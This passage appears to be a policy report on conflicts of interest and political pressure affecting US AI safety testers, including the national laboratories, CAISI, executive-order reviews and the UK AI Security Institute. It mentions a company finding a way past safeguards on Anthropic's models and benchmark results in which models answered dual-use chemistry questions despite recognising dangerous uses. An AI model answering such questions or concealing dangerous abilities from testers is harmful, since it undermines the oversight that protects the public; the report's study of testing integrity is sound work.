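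The agreement must also divide the rights in "AI artifacts", which the clause defines very broadly. They include models and their outputs, test and evaluation suites, and model cards, which describe what a model can do and where it fails. If the Ashdown center and Quillon built a set of biology tests during a Genesis project, Quillon could negotiate for rights in the tests. The center might then need Quillon's permission to use them on a competitor's model. This may rarely happen, because most Genesis projects concern subjects like fusion and critical minerals. A laboratory that also tests models for safety should still keep its test questions out of Genesis projects.

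Sharing results with allies is difficult too. For two years after a project with protected data ends, the partners need the department's permission to give non-public results to any organization under foreign control. That would include the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests many of the same models.

The clause requires each laboratory to have a conflict-of-interest policy that covers both its key staff and the organization, report any actual or potential conflict to the contracting officer, and work out a plan with the department to deal with it. This is more than the FAR's FFRDC provisions spell out. But the clause applies only to work under this funding program, which would not normally include a safety test of OpenAI's next model.

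NIST, the parent agency of CAISSI, joined the laboratories in the Genesis Mission on August 4, 2026. NIST (2026) named two efforts it would run through its centers for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure, which are separate from CAISSI. CAISSI also has its own agreements with developers.

### Tester, customer and research partner

By the end of 2025, Los Alamos had tested one OpenAI model and was running another on its classified supercomputer. The laboratory's sponsor also had a research memorandum with the company. Critics could reasonably see these ties as a threat to honest testing.

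A bad test result could embarrass Los Alamos as a customer, since it uses OpenAI's technology for its own work on biological safeguards. The laboratory could fairly answer that a model that is risky in the hands of the public may be safe on a closed network with vetted users. Its roles as tester and customer also don't appear well separated. Nick Generous, one of the pilot's four authors, is listed in the laboratory's National Security AI Office, whose director had welcomed the Venado deal as a chance to do what "seemed impossible just a few years ago".

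Another worry is that tests become a way to win business. OpenAI cited its biology work with Los Alamos when it announced the Venado agreement, and Anthropic listed its nuclear classifier alongside the rollout of Claude at Livermore when it joined Genesis. A company that expects a test to lead to a larger deal will prefer testers who are pleasant to work with, and laboratories that want the next model can infer this without being told.

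The counterargument is that a laboratory with no ties to developers would be a worse tester. It could test a model with classified questions only if the model ran on a classified network, as o3 does on Venado. Its staff would also have less practice. At a joint event in 2025, more than 1,000 scientists from nine laboratories tried AI models on problems from their own fields, which gave OpenAI useful feedback but also taught the scientists where the models fail. The Los Alamos team learned about the red button only by watching people use ChatGPT beside real equipment.

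The companies also depend on the laboratories. Anthropic could not have obtained NNSA's list of nuclear warning signs from a private evaluator. Several developers compete for the laboratories' attention, and a laboratory director who can switch from Claude to ChatGPT or Gemini is harder to pressure than one with a single supplier.

There is no public evidence that a laboratory has changed or buried a result to please an AI company. The pilot offers mild evidence against it. The paper on it reported that the group with ChatGPT did better, which it called consistent with a real increase in skill, but it also described the product's mistakes. Still, it is hard to say which result OpenAI would have preferred, because a finding that ChatGPT helps beginners with biology is both a warning about weapons and an advertisement to scientists. OpenAI described the project in January 2025 as a test of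 bioweapons risk, and by December as a study of how scientists can use AI safely in laboratories.

One small study cannot show that the whole system is free of pressure. The nuclear results are secret, the agreements behind the Los Alamos and NNSA tests are unpublished, and outsiders do not know whether OpenAI saw the pilot before publication or why publication took 17 months. The public record is consistent with either heavy pressure on the laboratories or none.

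The evidence that close ties improve testing is also weaker than the laboratories suggest. The published pilot used a version of ChatGPT available to any paying subscriber, so the partnership with OpenAI was not essential to it. The nuclear work is a better example, because it combined secret knowledge with a company's private systems. But the public evidence from that work shows only a better safeguard, not more thorough testing.

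The Energy Department could learn more by giving one model to two laboratories, one that relies on the developer's products and one that does not, and comparing their reports. It would have trouble finding a laboratory that does not rely on them, since all 17 national laboratories now belong to a consortium that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google help to supply.

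## Which conflict rules bind a testing institute inside government?

No contractor operates CAISSI, and its testers are federal employees. Criminal conflict-of-interest law therefore applies to them, instead of the contractor rules that apply to Ashdown University, and they can go to prison for violating it.

### The ban on acting in one's own interest

Section 208 of title 18 of the US Code bars federal employees from taking part in matters that affect their own finances. *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009), from the Office of Government Ethics, contains the regulation that explains the statute. The ban applies only if the employee takes part "personally and substantially" in a "particular matter", meaning one that focuses on specific people or companies, or on a small identifiable group of them. She must also know about the financial interest,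 and the matter must have a "direct and predictable effect" on it.

Supervising a test counts as taking part, and approving one critical step can too. Minor administrative help does not count. In one of the regulation's examples, a personnel specialist owns $20,000 of stock in a company that her agency is investigating. She may still tell the investigators how many people they can hire.

The ban also covers the interests of the employee's spouse, minor children and business partners, any organization that employs her, and any company she is negotiating with for a job. A CAISSI evaluator in job talks with Quillon therefore cannot test Quillon's model. The Defense Department's rules for FFRDC staff have no such specific provision.

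The possible gain or loss can be any size, but it must be a real possibility, and the regulation excludes effects that depend on speculative events. An evaluator accused of a violation could therefore argue that a bad report would hurt the developer only if customers, journalists or the White House reacted to it. She could point out that, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, nobody in the federal government or at the frontier developers has a legal duty to listen to the institute. The evaluator's argument would be weaker if agencies used the test to decide which models to buy. A cautious ethics officer would apply the ban to any test of a named company's model.

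### Alphabet shares and Anthropic shares

The regulation exempts small holdings of publicly traded securities. The limit depends on how the matter affects the company:

- $15,000 if the company is a party to the matter, as the developer of the model under test would be.
- $25,000 if the company is not a party but the matter affects it, as a test might affect a competitor.
- $25,000 in any one company, and $50,000 in all affected companies together, if the matter is a general one, such as a standard for every developer.

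Shares owned by a spouse or minor child count towards these limits. The limits are still current. The Department of Commerce's *Conflicts of Interest and Disqualifications* (2019) gives the same three, and the Office of Government Ethics lists no change to them among its rules since 2023.

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and the Office of Government Ethics generally treats a matter that affects a subsidiary as also affecting its parent. An official may therefore test Google's Gemini while holding $10,000 of Alphabet shares, but not while holding $40,000.

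The second official may also have to stay out of tests of Anthropic's Claude. Alphabet competes with Anthropic and also owns part of it, so it is hard to predict whether a bad result for Claude would help or hurt Alphabet. The ban covers both gains and losses, so an ethics officer would not need to determine which was more likely.

The exemptions cover only securities that are registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission and listed on an exchange. Before Anthropic's shares were listed, an official with $500 of its stock therefore needed a waiver to test Claude. The shares began trading on November 19, 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026), and an official with $10,000 of them can now test Claude without a waiver.

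The table assumes that the official's family has no other affected holdings and that the work would affect the company whose shares she owns.

| Holding | May she test that company's model? | May she test a competitor's model? | May she help write a standard for all developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 of Alphabet shares | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $20,000 of Alphabet shares | No | Yes | Yes |
| $40,000 of Alphabet shares | No | No | No |
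| Any Anthropic shares before November 19, 2026 | No | No | No |
| $10,000 of listed Anthropic shares now | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $40,000 of listed Anthropic shares now | No | No | No |
| Stock options in either company | No | No | No |

Stock options get no exemption because the regulation's definition of a security excludes them. A Department of Commerce recusal chart (2021) groups them with real estate. Unvested stock, which a company has promised but not yet handed over, probably gets no exemption either. This matters for recruitment because AI companies pay many of their researchers partly in options or unvested stock.

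Researchers cannot always sell their shares right away. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reported that Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. A researcher who left for CAISSI under a similar limit might have to recuse herself from work on Claude until she could sell the rest.

A holding can also grow past the limit. An official with $14,000 of Anthropic shares would have to stop testing Claude once she knew they were worth more than $15,000, unless she sold the excess. The regulation suggests a standing order with a broker to sell any excess automatically.

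The rules are more lenient for funds. An employee may hold up to $50,000 in funds that concentrate on one industry, and any amount in diversified mutual funds. If Alphabet made up 5% of a diversified fund, an official with $1 million in the fund would indirectly own $50,000 of Alphabet and could still test Gemini. This is fairly sensible, because even a large fall in Alphabet's share price would have little effect on the fund's value.

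### Waivers and disclosure

An official with too many shares can ask for a waiver. To grant it, the person responsible for appointing her must decide in writing, before she does the work, that the interest is not large enough to be likely to affect her integrity. Members of the public can request a copy, which makes these waivers easier to discover than those under the contractor rules.

The Commerce Department could avoid much of this by banning its AI testers from owning developers' shares. At present it bars particular investments only at the patent office, although it may require new staff to sell some investments depending on their position, according to the Department of Commerce's *2022 Summary of Ethics Rules for Prospective Employees* (2022). Other agencies are stricter. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for instance, prohibits its employees from owning funds that concentrate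 on the companies it directly regulates. Federal employees whose agency orders them to sell may be able to defer the tax on any gains, so a ban would cost CAISI's staff less than it might seem.

New employees in posts that require a confidential financial report have 30 days to file it, and the ethics office then has 60 days to review it. An evaluator could therefore test several models before anyone checked what shares she owns. The criminal ban would apply from her first day, but until that check, compliance would depend on her own knowledge and honesty.

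The Office of Government Ethics' *Ethics Program Review* (2026) found delays beyond these at the Commerce Department. In a sample of 40 confidential reports from new staff in 2025, only 27 arrived on time, and the department's ethics office reviewed 30 within 60 days. That office had lost staff, and its senior leadership had changed three times within five months. The department has 13 bureaus, so the sample does not show how well CAISSI's employees complied.

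There may be more serious conflicts higher up, since a tester who owns no shares may work for someone who owns many. *Corporate Capture at Commerce* (Everson and Pasternak 2026), a study for the watchdog group Public Citizen, found apparent conflicts among more than a quarter of the Commerce Department's senior officials appointed by President Trump. An apparent conflict is not a crime, and recusal can often resolve it.

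Prosecutions under section 208 are rare. TRAC, a service that compiles federal enforcement records, lists two for the whole government in fiscal year 2026 in *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*. That could mean most employees obey the law or investigators seldom discover violations. The law probably works mainly by making people ask an ethics lawyer before they take on a task.

### Pay from a developer during government service

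Section 209 of the same title makes it a crime for an outsider to pay a federal employee for government work, and for the employee to accept. Without it, Quillon could top up the salaries of CAISSI's evaluators to match what its own staff earn.

The US Tech Force, a federal recruitment program, has raised the question of how far this ban extends. The program brings managers from more than 20 companies, including OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft, into government while they are on leave from their employers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026). Most would expect to keep receiving company stock they had earned before leaving.

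The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) that employees on leave from a company could generally keep vesting in its stock while working for the government. The office reasoned that the company was not paying for government service, because it had granted the stock for earlier work and vesting would continue during any other kind of leave. The office assumed that each employee would stay out of matters affecting her company and have no policymaking role, and that the company was large and publicly traded, with many kinds of customers.

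Several of these assumptions fit CAISSI badly. OpenAI was still privately held in March 2026, and the lawyers did not consider start-up stock. They also warned that a company's dealings with a small agency could be a problem if a contract between the two made up a large share of the agency's money. CAISSI is small and deals closely with only a few developers.

Recusal would also be more drastic at CAISSI than at most agencies. A manager on leave from OpenAI is still its employee, so section 208 treats OpenAI's financial interests as if they were hers, and the exemptions for small shareholdings do not help. She could not test OpenAI's models, or test Claude or Gemini whenever the results would directly affect OpenAI, which might leave her with very little to do.

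Richard Painter, a White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, told Nextgov/FCW that advising on AI while holding AI stock would have been "a no-go" in that administration. The article does not connect the Tech Force with CAISI, but CAISI needs the kind of people the program was designed to attract.

### Moving between the institute and the companies

An evaluator who wants to join a developer must stop working on its models as soon as she starts seeking a job there. Guidance from the Department of Commerce (2026) treats sending a résumé as seeking employment, but not asking for an application form. If the company shows no interest for two months after she sends the résumé, she no longer counts as seeking a job there.

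After she leaves, the law mostly limits what she may say to the government and seldom prevents her from taking the job. If she worked personally and substantially on a specific matter involving a company, she may never represent that company before the government on that matter. Senior employees also may not lobby their former agency for a year. The Department of Commerce's *Senior Employee Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2026) defines senior employees as civilian staff with base pay of at least $197,220.

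An evaluator could therefore test Quillon's model in March, send Quillon a résumé in April and start work there in June without breaking the rules, as long as she stopped all work on Quillon before sending the résumé. The rules would not cover the months before that, when she might already have been hoping for the job.

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic to lead its work on beneficial uses of AI. She was director when the institute signed its first agreement with Anthropic, six months before she left. The post-employment law would probably bar her from representing Anthropic to the government on that agreement, but it did not stop her from taking the job. There is no public evidence that she favored Anthropic as director, but her move shows the institute's remaining staff that developers value their experience.

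A separate rule on impartiality also applies to officials who come from industry. An official should normally stay out of specific matters involving a former employer for a year, unless the agency authorizes her to take part. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, headed the institute for four days before the White House removed him. If he had stayed, he would have needed an authorization to take part in any decision about testing Anthropic's model, Claude, during that year.

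### What the employee rules leave out

These rules apply to individuals and mainly concern money. They do much less to address an organization's dependence on the companies it tests.

One of the regulation's examples resembles Ashdown's robotics grant. A university researcher is a temporary government adviser on the safety of a heart device, and the device's maker is also paying her university to help develop a kidney device. She may advise on the heart device because nothing suggests that her advice would affect the kidney contract.

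If an Ashdown roboticist became a temporary adviser to CAISSI, the same reasoning might let her judge Quillon's model. But under the contractor rules, Ashdown could have an organizational conflict merely because the grant might impair its objectivity. The contractor rules are vaguer and lack criminal penalties, but they cover more in this respect.

The regulation also exempts federal salaries. An official may help decide whether to privatize a whole government service even if this would eliminate her own job. CAISSI's staff could similarly lose their jobs if developers stopped supplying unreleased models, but section 208 would not require them to recuse themselves because of their salaries. The exemption is unavoidable, since without it hardly any official could take part in a decision about her own agency, but it leaves the strictest conflict law in this field without a remedy for the most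 obvious pressure on CAISSI's staff, which is to keep developers cooperating.

The contractor rules do not apply to CAISI because it is part of the government. Federal agencies usually cannot add private funds to their budgets without permission from Congress, which the law on CRADAs gives for joint research. No equivalent rule limits how much an agency may depend on a company for access to the company's models.

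The institute's main funding is federal, so developers have little direct financial influence over it. In 2026 it had about $15 million, according to Transformer, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. But this small budget makes it more reliant on companies for what it cannot buy or build itself.

Congress has not written CAISSI's duties into law. The proposed AI Security and Innovation Act would do so, raise the institute's authorized funding to $20 million, and order a study of whether it should leave NIST and have more authority. Those changes would make it harder for an administration to abolish the institute, but developers could still refuse to cooperate unless Congress also gave it a right of access.

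### The agreements with developers

The institute first gained access to unreleased models through agreements it signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and later renegotiated. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes their central promise, that NIST would "receive access to major new models" before and after release. The institute also planned to do joint research with the two companies and give them feedback on how to make their models safer.

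This is a useful promise, but "access" can mean many things. Quillon could let CAISSI send questions to a finished chatbot, as a customer would. It could also supply a version without safeguards, show the model's hidden reasoning and answer questions about its training. CAISSI might need all of these to tell whether a dangerous ability was absent or hidden.

The public descriptions do not specify how long access lasts, who chooses the tests, or whether a developer can object to a report. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing and did not include every frontier developer.

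In May 2026 the institute reached further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its coverage became more even because it no longer relied on only two companies for access to unreleased models. But later that month the Commerce Department removed the description of the new agreements from its website without giving a reason, Transformer reported.

The agreements may still be in effect despite the removal. Two people familiar with the institute told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models. But outsiders now have even less evidence of what the companies promised. If one developer gave CAISI a month with a model and another gave it two days, the public might not know, and might assume that two short reports were equally thorough.

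The agreements help CAISSI stay neutral in a way the laboratories' agreements may not, because NIST does not run Claude or ChatGPT on a nuclear weapons computer. CAISSI therefore has less reason than Los Alamos to protect a tool its colleagues depend on.

### Thirty days under Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told several agencies to design a voluntary system for examining models before release. It works in three steps:

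1. The agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models", and a developer can ask for this decision while a model is still under development.
3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners, whom it chooses together with the government.

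The order gives CAISSI no guaranteed role. The Commerce Department is only consulted, through NIST's director, and the NSA makes the main decision. The order also concerns cyber abilities, so a model mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens might not qualify. CAISSI would have to rely on its own agreements to examine such a model before release.

The order rules out using this system to create a mandatory license or approval process. Quillon could decline to take part and still release its model without penalty under the order. It could also take part on narrow terms. Thirty days is a maximum, so three would be enough, and the order allows for confidentiality rules and limits on how the government uses the model.

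A developer could usually influence the testers without refusing access outright, by supplying its next model later or with fewer features. If CAISI's staff softened a test to keep their access, they would receive no payment or other personal benefit that section 208 covers.

The Congressional Research Service says there may be gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria cover too few models, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that participating companies may face more probing questions about how they built and trained their models. A developer that wants to conceal problems with its model therefore has more reason to decline than one whose model is safe.

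But declining a voluntary review also has risks. The administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, and it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. A company that refused a review might expect similar treatment, which gives the government considerable leverage and probably makes outright refusal by a large American developer unlikely.

But the testers do not have that leverage. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but its evaluations had little influence on the decision. Senior officials and several business leaders competed to persuade the president. A developer in that position gains more from an ally in the White House than from a good report, and it risks little by annoying the testers as long as it keeps that ally.

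### A chemistry test built with Scale AI

The institute also needs help to build its tests. On October 28, 2026, the company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with CAISSI. The questions cover knowledge that could be used for harmless or dangerous purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem as the first result of a CRADA announced in February 2025.

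Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the questions. They were generally right about half the time, and the best reached about 67%. Models often identified a possible dangerous use for a question and answered it anyway. They also did not answer more readily as the likely benefit rose and the risk fell, although the researchers would have expected this with a well-designed safeguard.

In June 2025, four months after the CRADA was announced, Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale for about $14.3 billion and hired Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work. The shares reportedly carried no votes. Meta trains large general-purpose models, so Scale has helped write a government test for the models of both its part-owner and its part-owner's competitors.

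This resembles the problem of biased ground rules, but subpart 9.5 does not cover it because a CRADA is not a purchase. Section 208 does not help much either. It could stop a CAISI chemist who owned $40,000 of Meta shares from working on DualChem if the test would affect Meta, but it does not apply to Scale's own staff.

Scale's experts might choose questions that suit Meta's models, perhaps without meaning to. Someone might also leak the questions to Meta, which would be worse, because Scale has kept them private so that developers cannot prepare for them.

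There is no evidence that either happened, and the published findings reflect poorly on the industry as a whole. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government had chosen chemistry as the subject, and PhD-level evaluators reviewed the questions. These facts make crude favoritism less likely but do not rule out bias in the choice of individual questions.

CAISSI could reduce the risk with little effort. It could add a few hundred questions that Scale had never seen and check whether any developer's models did much worse on them than on the originals. It could also require Scale to record who had seen the original questions and keep them from anyone who worked with Meta. If CAISSI dropped Scale altogether, it would lose Scale's experience in building evaluations, which a small government office would struggle to match.

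### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government's AI Security Institute is also part of a department and relies on voluntary access, but Transformer reports that it has almost six times CAISSI's funding and more than three times its staff. OpenAI's published description of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's published description of Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISSI found.

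That is some evidence that a better-funded institute gets more out of the same companies, but it is not conclusive, because developers write these descriptions themselves and CAISI may have reported weaknesses privately. The comparison also shows that an institute can find embarrassing flaws without legal power over developers, at least when they want its expertise.

In 2025 the British government signed legally non-binding memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They cover both work with the institute and the use of the companies' AI in public services, so the government is a tester and a possible customer under the same documents. The US Energy Department has the same two roles with some of its suppliers.

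The institute's staff are civil servants, so they must declare shares and other business interests that their official position could help them advance, and must follow their department's instructions on keeping, selling or managing them. Unlike the United States, Britain sets no fixed amount below which an interest is automatically acceptable, so its system depends more on managers' judgment. The British system can be stricter about later jobs, because a department can delay a civil servant's move to a company or attach conditions to it, in some cases for up to two years.

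The British institute also accepts developers' help with research, which would worry a strict ethics lawyer. It runs the Alignment Project, which funds outside research on keeping advanced AI systems under human control. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business were among the backers when the project began with £15 million in July 2025. OpenAI added £5.6 million in February 2026, and by then the total had reached about £27 million.

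This money goes to outside researchers, not to the people who test OpenAI's models, and it is small compared with the institute's own budget. The risk would be greater if the institute relied on a developer to renew the fund each year while its evaluators were deciding how to describe that developer's next model. The institute could limit this risk by accepting several years' money in advance and giving developers no say in which projects receive it.

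## Who can stop a finding from being published?

A tester can do honest work that is never published. CAISI lost two directors between April and July 2026, and officials reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on AI models. Possible causes include pressure from AI companies, politics, and worries about national security. Politics or security worries could also stop an FFRDC from publishing.

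### CAISSI from April to November

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and most recently Anthropic, to run the institute. Within days it replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. The department said it had decided to move in a different direction while Burns was still going through the hiring process (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

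Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon, and SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed Burns out over his ties to the company. That is probably right, given the timing, but the department's statement did not mention Anthropic.

The instruction to pause publication is known only from unnamed sources. In June, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISSI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the story. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was reportedly one of those officials, and the instruction came amid concern that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISSI was to keep testing models and working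 with other agencies. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, told the Journal that the president's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort" but did not confirm or deny the instruction.

Fall resigned on July 20. The Commerce Department confirmed this on the record to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and an unnamed department official said the appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director three weeks earlier, took over as acting director. The department expected to announce a permanent director "in the coming weeks" but had not done so by November 8.

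That day the Associated Press published a story that ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, said that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters had described a plan to move three senior officials there, so the claim is plausible. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI.

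Critics told the Associated Press they feared someone might alter or mute the institute's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more attention and money. Both could happen, because an institute with so little money would benefit from a powerful patron but would also find it hard to refuse that patron's requests.

### What CAISSI still published

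The Associated Press reported that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research, but the institute released at least two assessments, both of Chinese models, after the June instruction.

CAISI (2026) released the first, which covered Z.ai's GLM-5.2, on July 17. It found the model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before. GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models used for comparison. It also seemed harder to hijack or trick than other Chinese models that anyone can download. A purely hostile tester might have left out this mildly favorable finding.

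The second was *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment with the British institute, UK AISI. The testers gave Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a simulated company network to attack in 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. In 41 other tasks, which involved exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser's code, Kimi K3 never took full control of the target, but the best models did so in about 20.

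CAISSI was therefore still publishing results about American models, but only for comparison with Chinese ones. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the results showed that these models were very good at hacking, but not how easily a criminal could get past the safeguards.

Members of both parties objected to the pause. In a June 30 letter, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, to let CAISSI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Budd accepted that the NSA should have a large role and wanted it to work with CAISSI.

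Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on August 13. In the letter, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), he asks for the specific reasons for the leadership changes, the blocked reports and the removal of documents about testing agreements. He describes Fall as "ousted", a stronger word than the Commerce Department's statements support.

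Khanna also complained that CAISI's latest assessments of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship. The administration's AI Action Plan had told the center to study how closely these models followed Chinese Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate". The omission is hard to explain as a favor to American developers, who would presumably have welcomed the findings.

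### Developers, politics or security?

The best evidence that developers could influence federal testing comes from the weeks before the June instruction. Trump had planned to sign the executive order on May 21 with technology executives present, but he called off the signing hours beforehand. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and the investor David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had all spoken with him between the previous night and that morning.

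Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported that the three had persuaded the White House to drop the order. But one of Axios's sources said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation", and Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. Some sources in Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) blamed scheduling conflicts that kept chief executives from attending the signing.

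Trump eventually signed a scaled-back order on June 2 (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The maximum review period before release had fallen from 90 days to 30. A shorter review helps a company that wants to release quickly, but that doesn't show that the callers asked for this particular change.

The developers also disagreed with one another. Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support for the voluntary testing system. Only about two weeks before Musk's call, xAI had agreed to let CAISI test its models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI in the week before the Journal's story about the pause.

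None of these accounts connects the calls in May with the instruction in June, and there is no evidence that a developer asked for the pause. Someone who wanted less federal testing might have welcomed both the calls and the instruction, but that shows only a motive.

The security explanation has more support. The executive order called for a classified test of models' hacking abilities and, as Budd's letter noted, let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Publishing CAISSI's own results on the same abilities might have revealed what the classified test measured. A pause while agencies worked this out would have been reasonable.

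But in July CAISSI published detailed hacking results for Kimi K3, including the American models' scores. This suggests that the rule had exceptions or that hacking scores weren't the sensitive part. The pause was supposed to last while agencies implemented the order. By September the White House had finished the new testing framework but had not released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Agencies may still have had other parts of the order to carry out, but by November the pause seemed long for a temporary measure.

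Political control would explain more of the year's events, including the changes of director. Several officials were competing to run AI policy. Kahn, citing a Washington Post story, recounts that the Commerce Department wanted to keep its lead on testing through CAISI while the intelligence agencies sought the job. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* describes a separate clash, in which Cairncross thought Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had become too involved. Officials in such a contest have a reason to quiet another department's testers even if no company asks them to.

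The most likely account is a mixture: officials had a real security concern, and some of them also wanted control. Developers' influence over the pause is possible, but it has the weakest support of the three. Several kinds of evidence could change this assessment:

- The instruction itself, if someone wrote it down. A list of dangerous details to withhold would support the security explanation, while a blanket ban on naming American companies would not.
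- Drafts of unpublished reports. If officials removed descriptions of attack methods, they were probably worried about misuse. If they removed a low score for one company, they were probably worried about that company.
- Records of contacts between developers and the officials involved in late May and early June.
- The pattern of later releases. If CAISSI published good news about American models and held back the bad, security could not be the whole explanation.

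Outsiders have had little success getting such records. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents about the testing framework. The government handed over 132 pages in September, but the AI critic Gary Marcus thought they revealed very little (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). The administration later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the non-profit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

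### Bias against a company the government dislikes

A government that can suppress a bad finding about a friendly developer can also exaggerate one about an unfriendly developer. Anthropic was the obvious candidate for such exaggeration in 2026.

After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, the government labeled the company a supply chain risk. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) notes that officials usually reserve this label for foreign adversaries. Yet Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model by April, and that the White House began drafting guidance that month to let other agencies get around the label.

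A second dispute began in June. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a way past the safeguards on Mythos and another model, Fable. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the problem to Bessent, although testing AI models was CAISSI's job, not the Treasury's. On June 12 Lutnick told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the government would impose export controls on the models. Anthropic took them offline.

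Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had fixed the problem. CAISI and the NSA decided that the changes were not good enough, a US official told Axios (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026), and Anthropic made more. The models returned on July 1.

The government had grounds for its position. An administration official told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that Anthropic had released the models knowing that someone could get past the safeguards. Two agencies with different expertise then found the first fixes inadequate. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was also on hold in early July.

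But cybersecurity experts wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same weakness, and those models stayed online. Kahn had reported in May that the government was watching the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 less closely than that of Mythos, even though British tests found the two almost equally capable. Anthropic insisted it had received explicit approval to release Fable. Some of Axios's sources made the dispute sound personal. One official said "everybody" had called Anthropic a bad actor, and a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that an "attitude fix" might settle it.

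None of this shows that CAISSI's testers treated Anthropic unfairly. Their judgment of the fixes may have been completely accurate. But an accurate test of one company can still mislead people if nobody applies it to the others. Suppose CAISSI tried Amazon's method on Anthropic's models and correctly reported that it worked. Customers might then switch to a competitor whose model had the same flaw.

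The simplest protection is to try the same attack on every comparable model and publish all the results. Officials who stop publication remove that protection. Without a published comparison, Anthropic could not cite results that cleared it, if there were any, and the government could not use the results to show that it had been fair.

The treatment of Burns may have made this worse. At most, the impartiality rule would have kept him out of decisions about Anthropic for a year, but he was dropped altogether. A CAISI evaluator who hoped for promotion could reasonably conclude that a connection with Anthropic would hurt their career, and might hesitate to write that Claude had done well.

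### What an FFRDC's sponsor controls

Moving the tests to an FFRDC would put an operator between the testers and the government, but the sponsor would still have several ways to stop a report. Take the Ashdown center's test of Quillon's model for the Energy Department:

- Funding. Nearly all of the center's money is federal. The department could let the AI testing budget lapse at the end of a year without giving a reason.
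- Tasks. The department decides what work to order, so it could cancel the Quillon test or ask for a test of a Chinese model instead.
- Release review. The department could classify the results, after which publishing them would be a crime.
- Renewal. The department could decline to extend the sponsoring agreement.
- Choice of operator. The department could open the contract to other bidders, as it did at Los Alamos before Triad took over in 2018.

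The threat to replace the operator is the most dramatic of these but probably the least useful for stopping a single report, because changing who runs a large laboratory takes years and attracts attention. Cutting a task is faster and draws less attention. If the department never ordered the next round of AI tests, Ashdown might struggle to prove that this was punishment.

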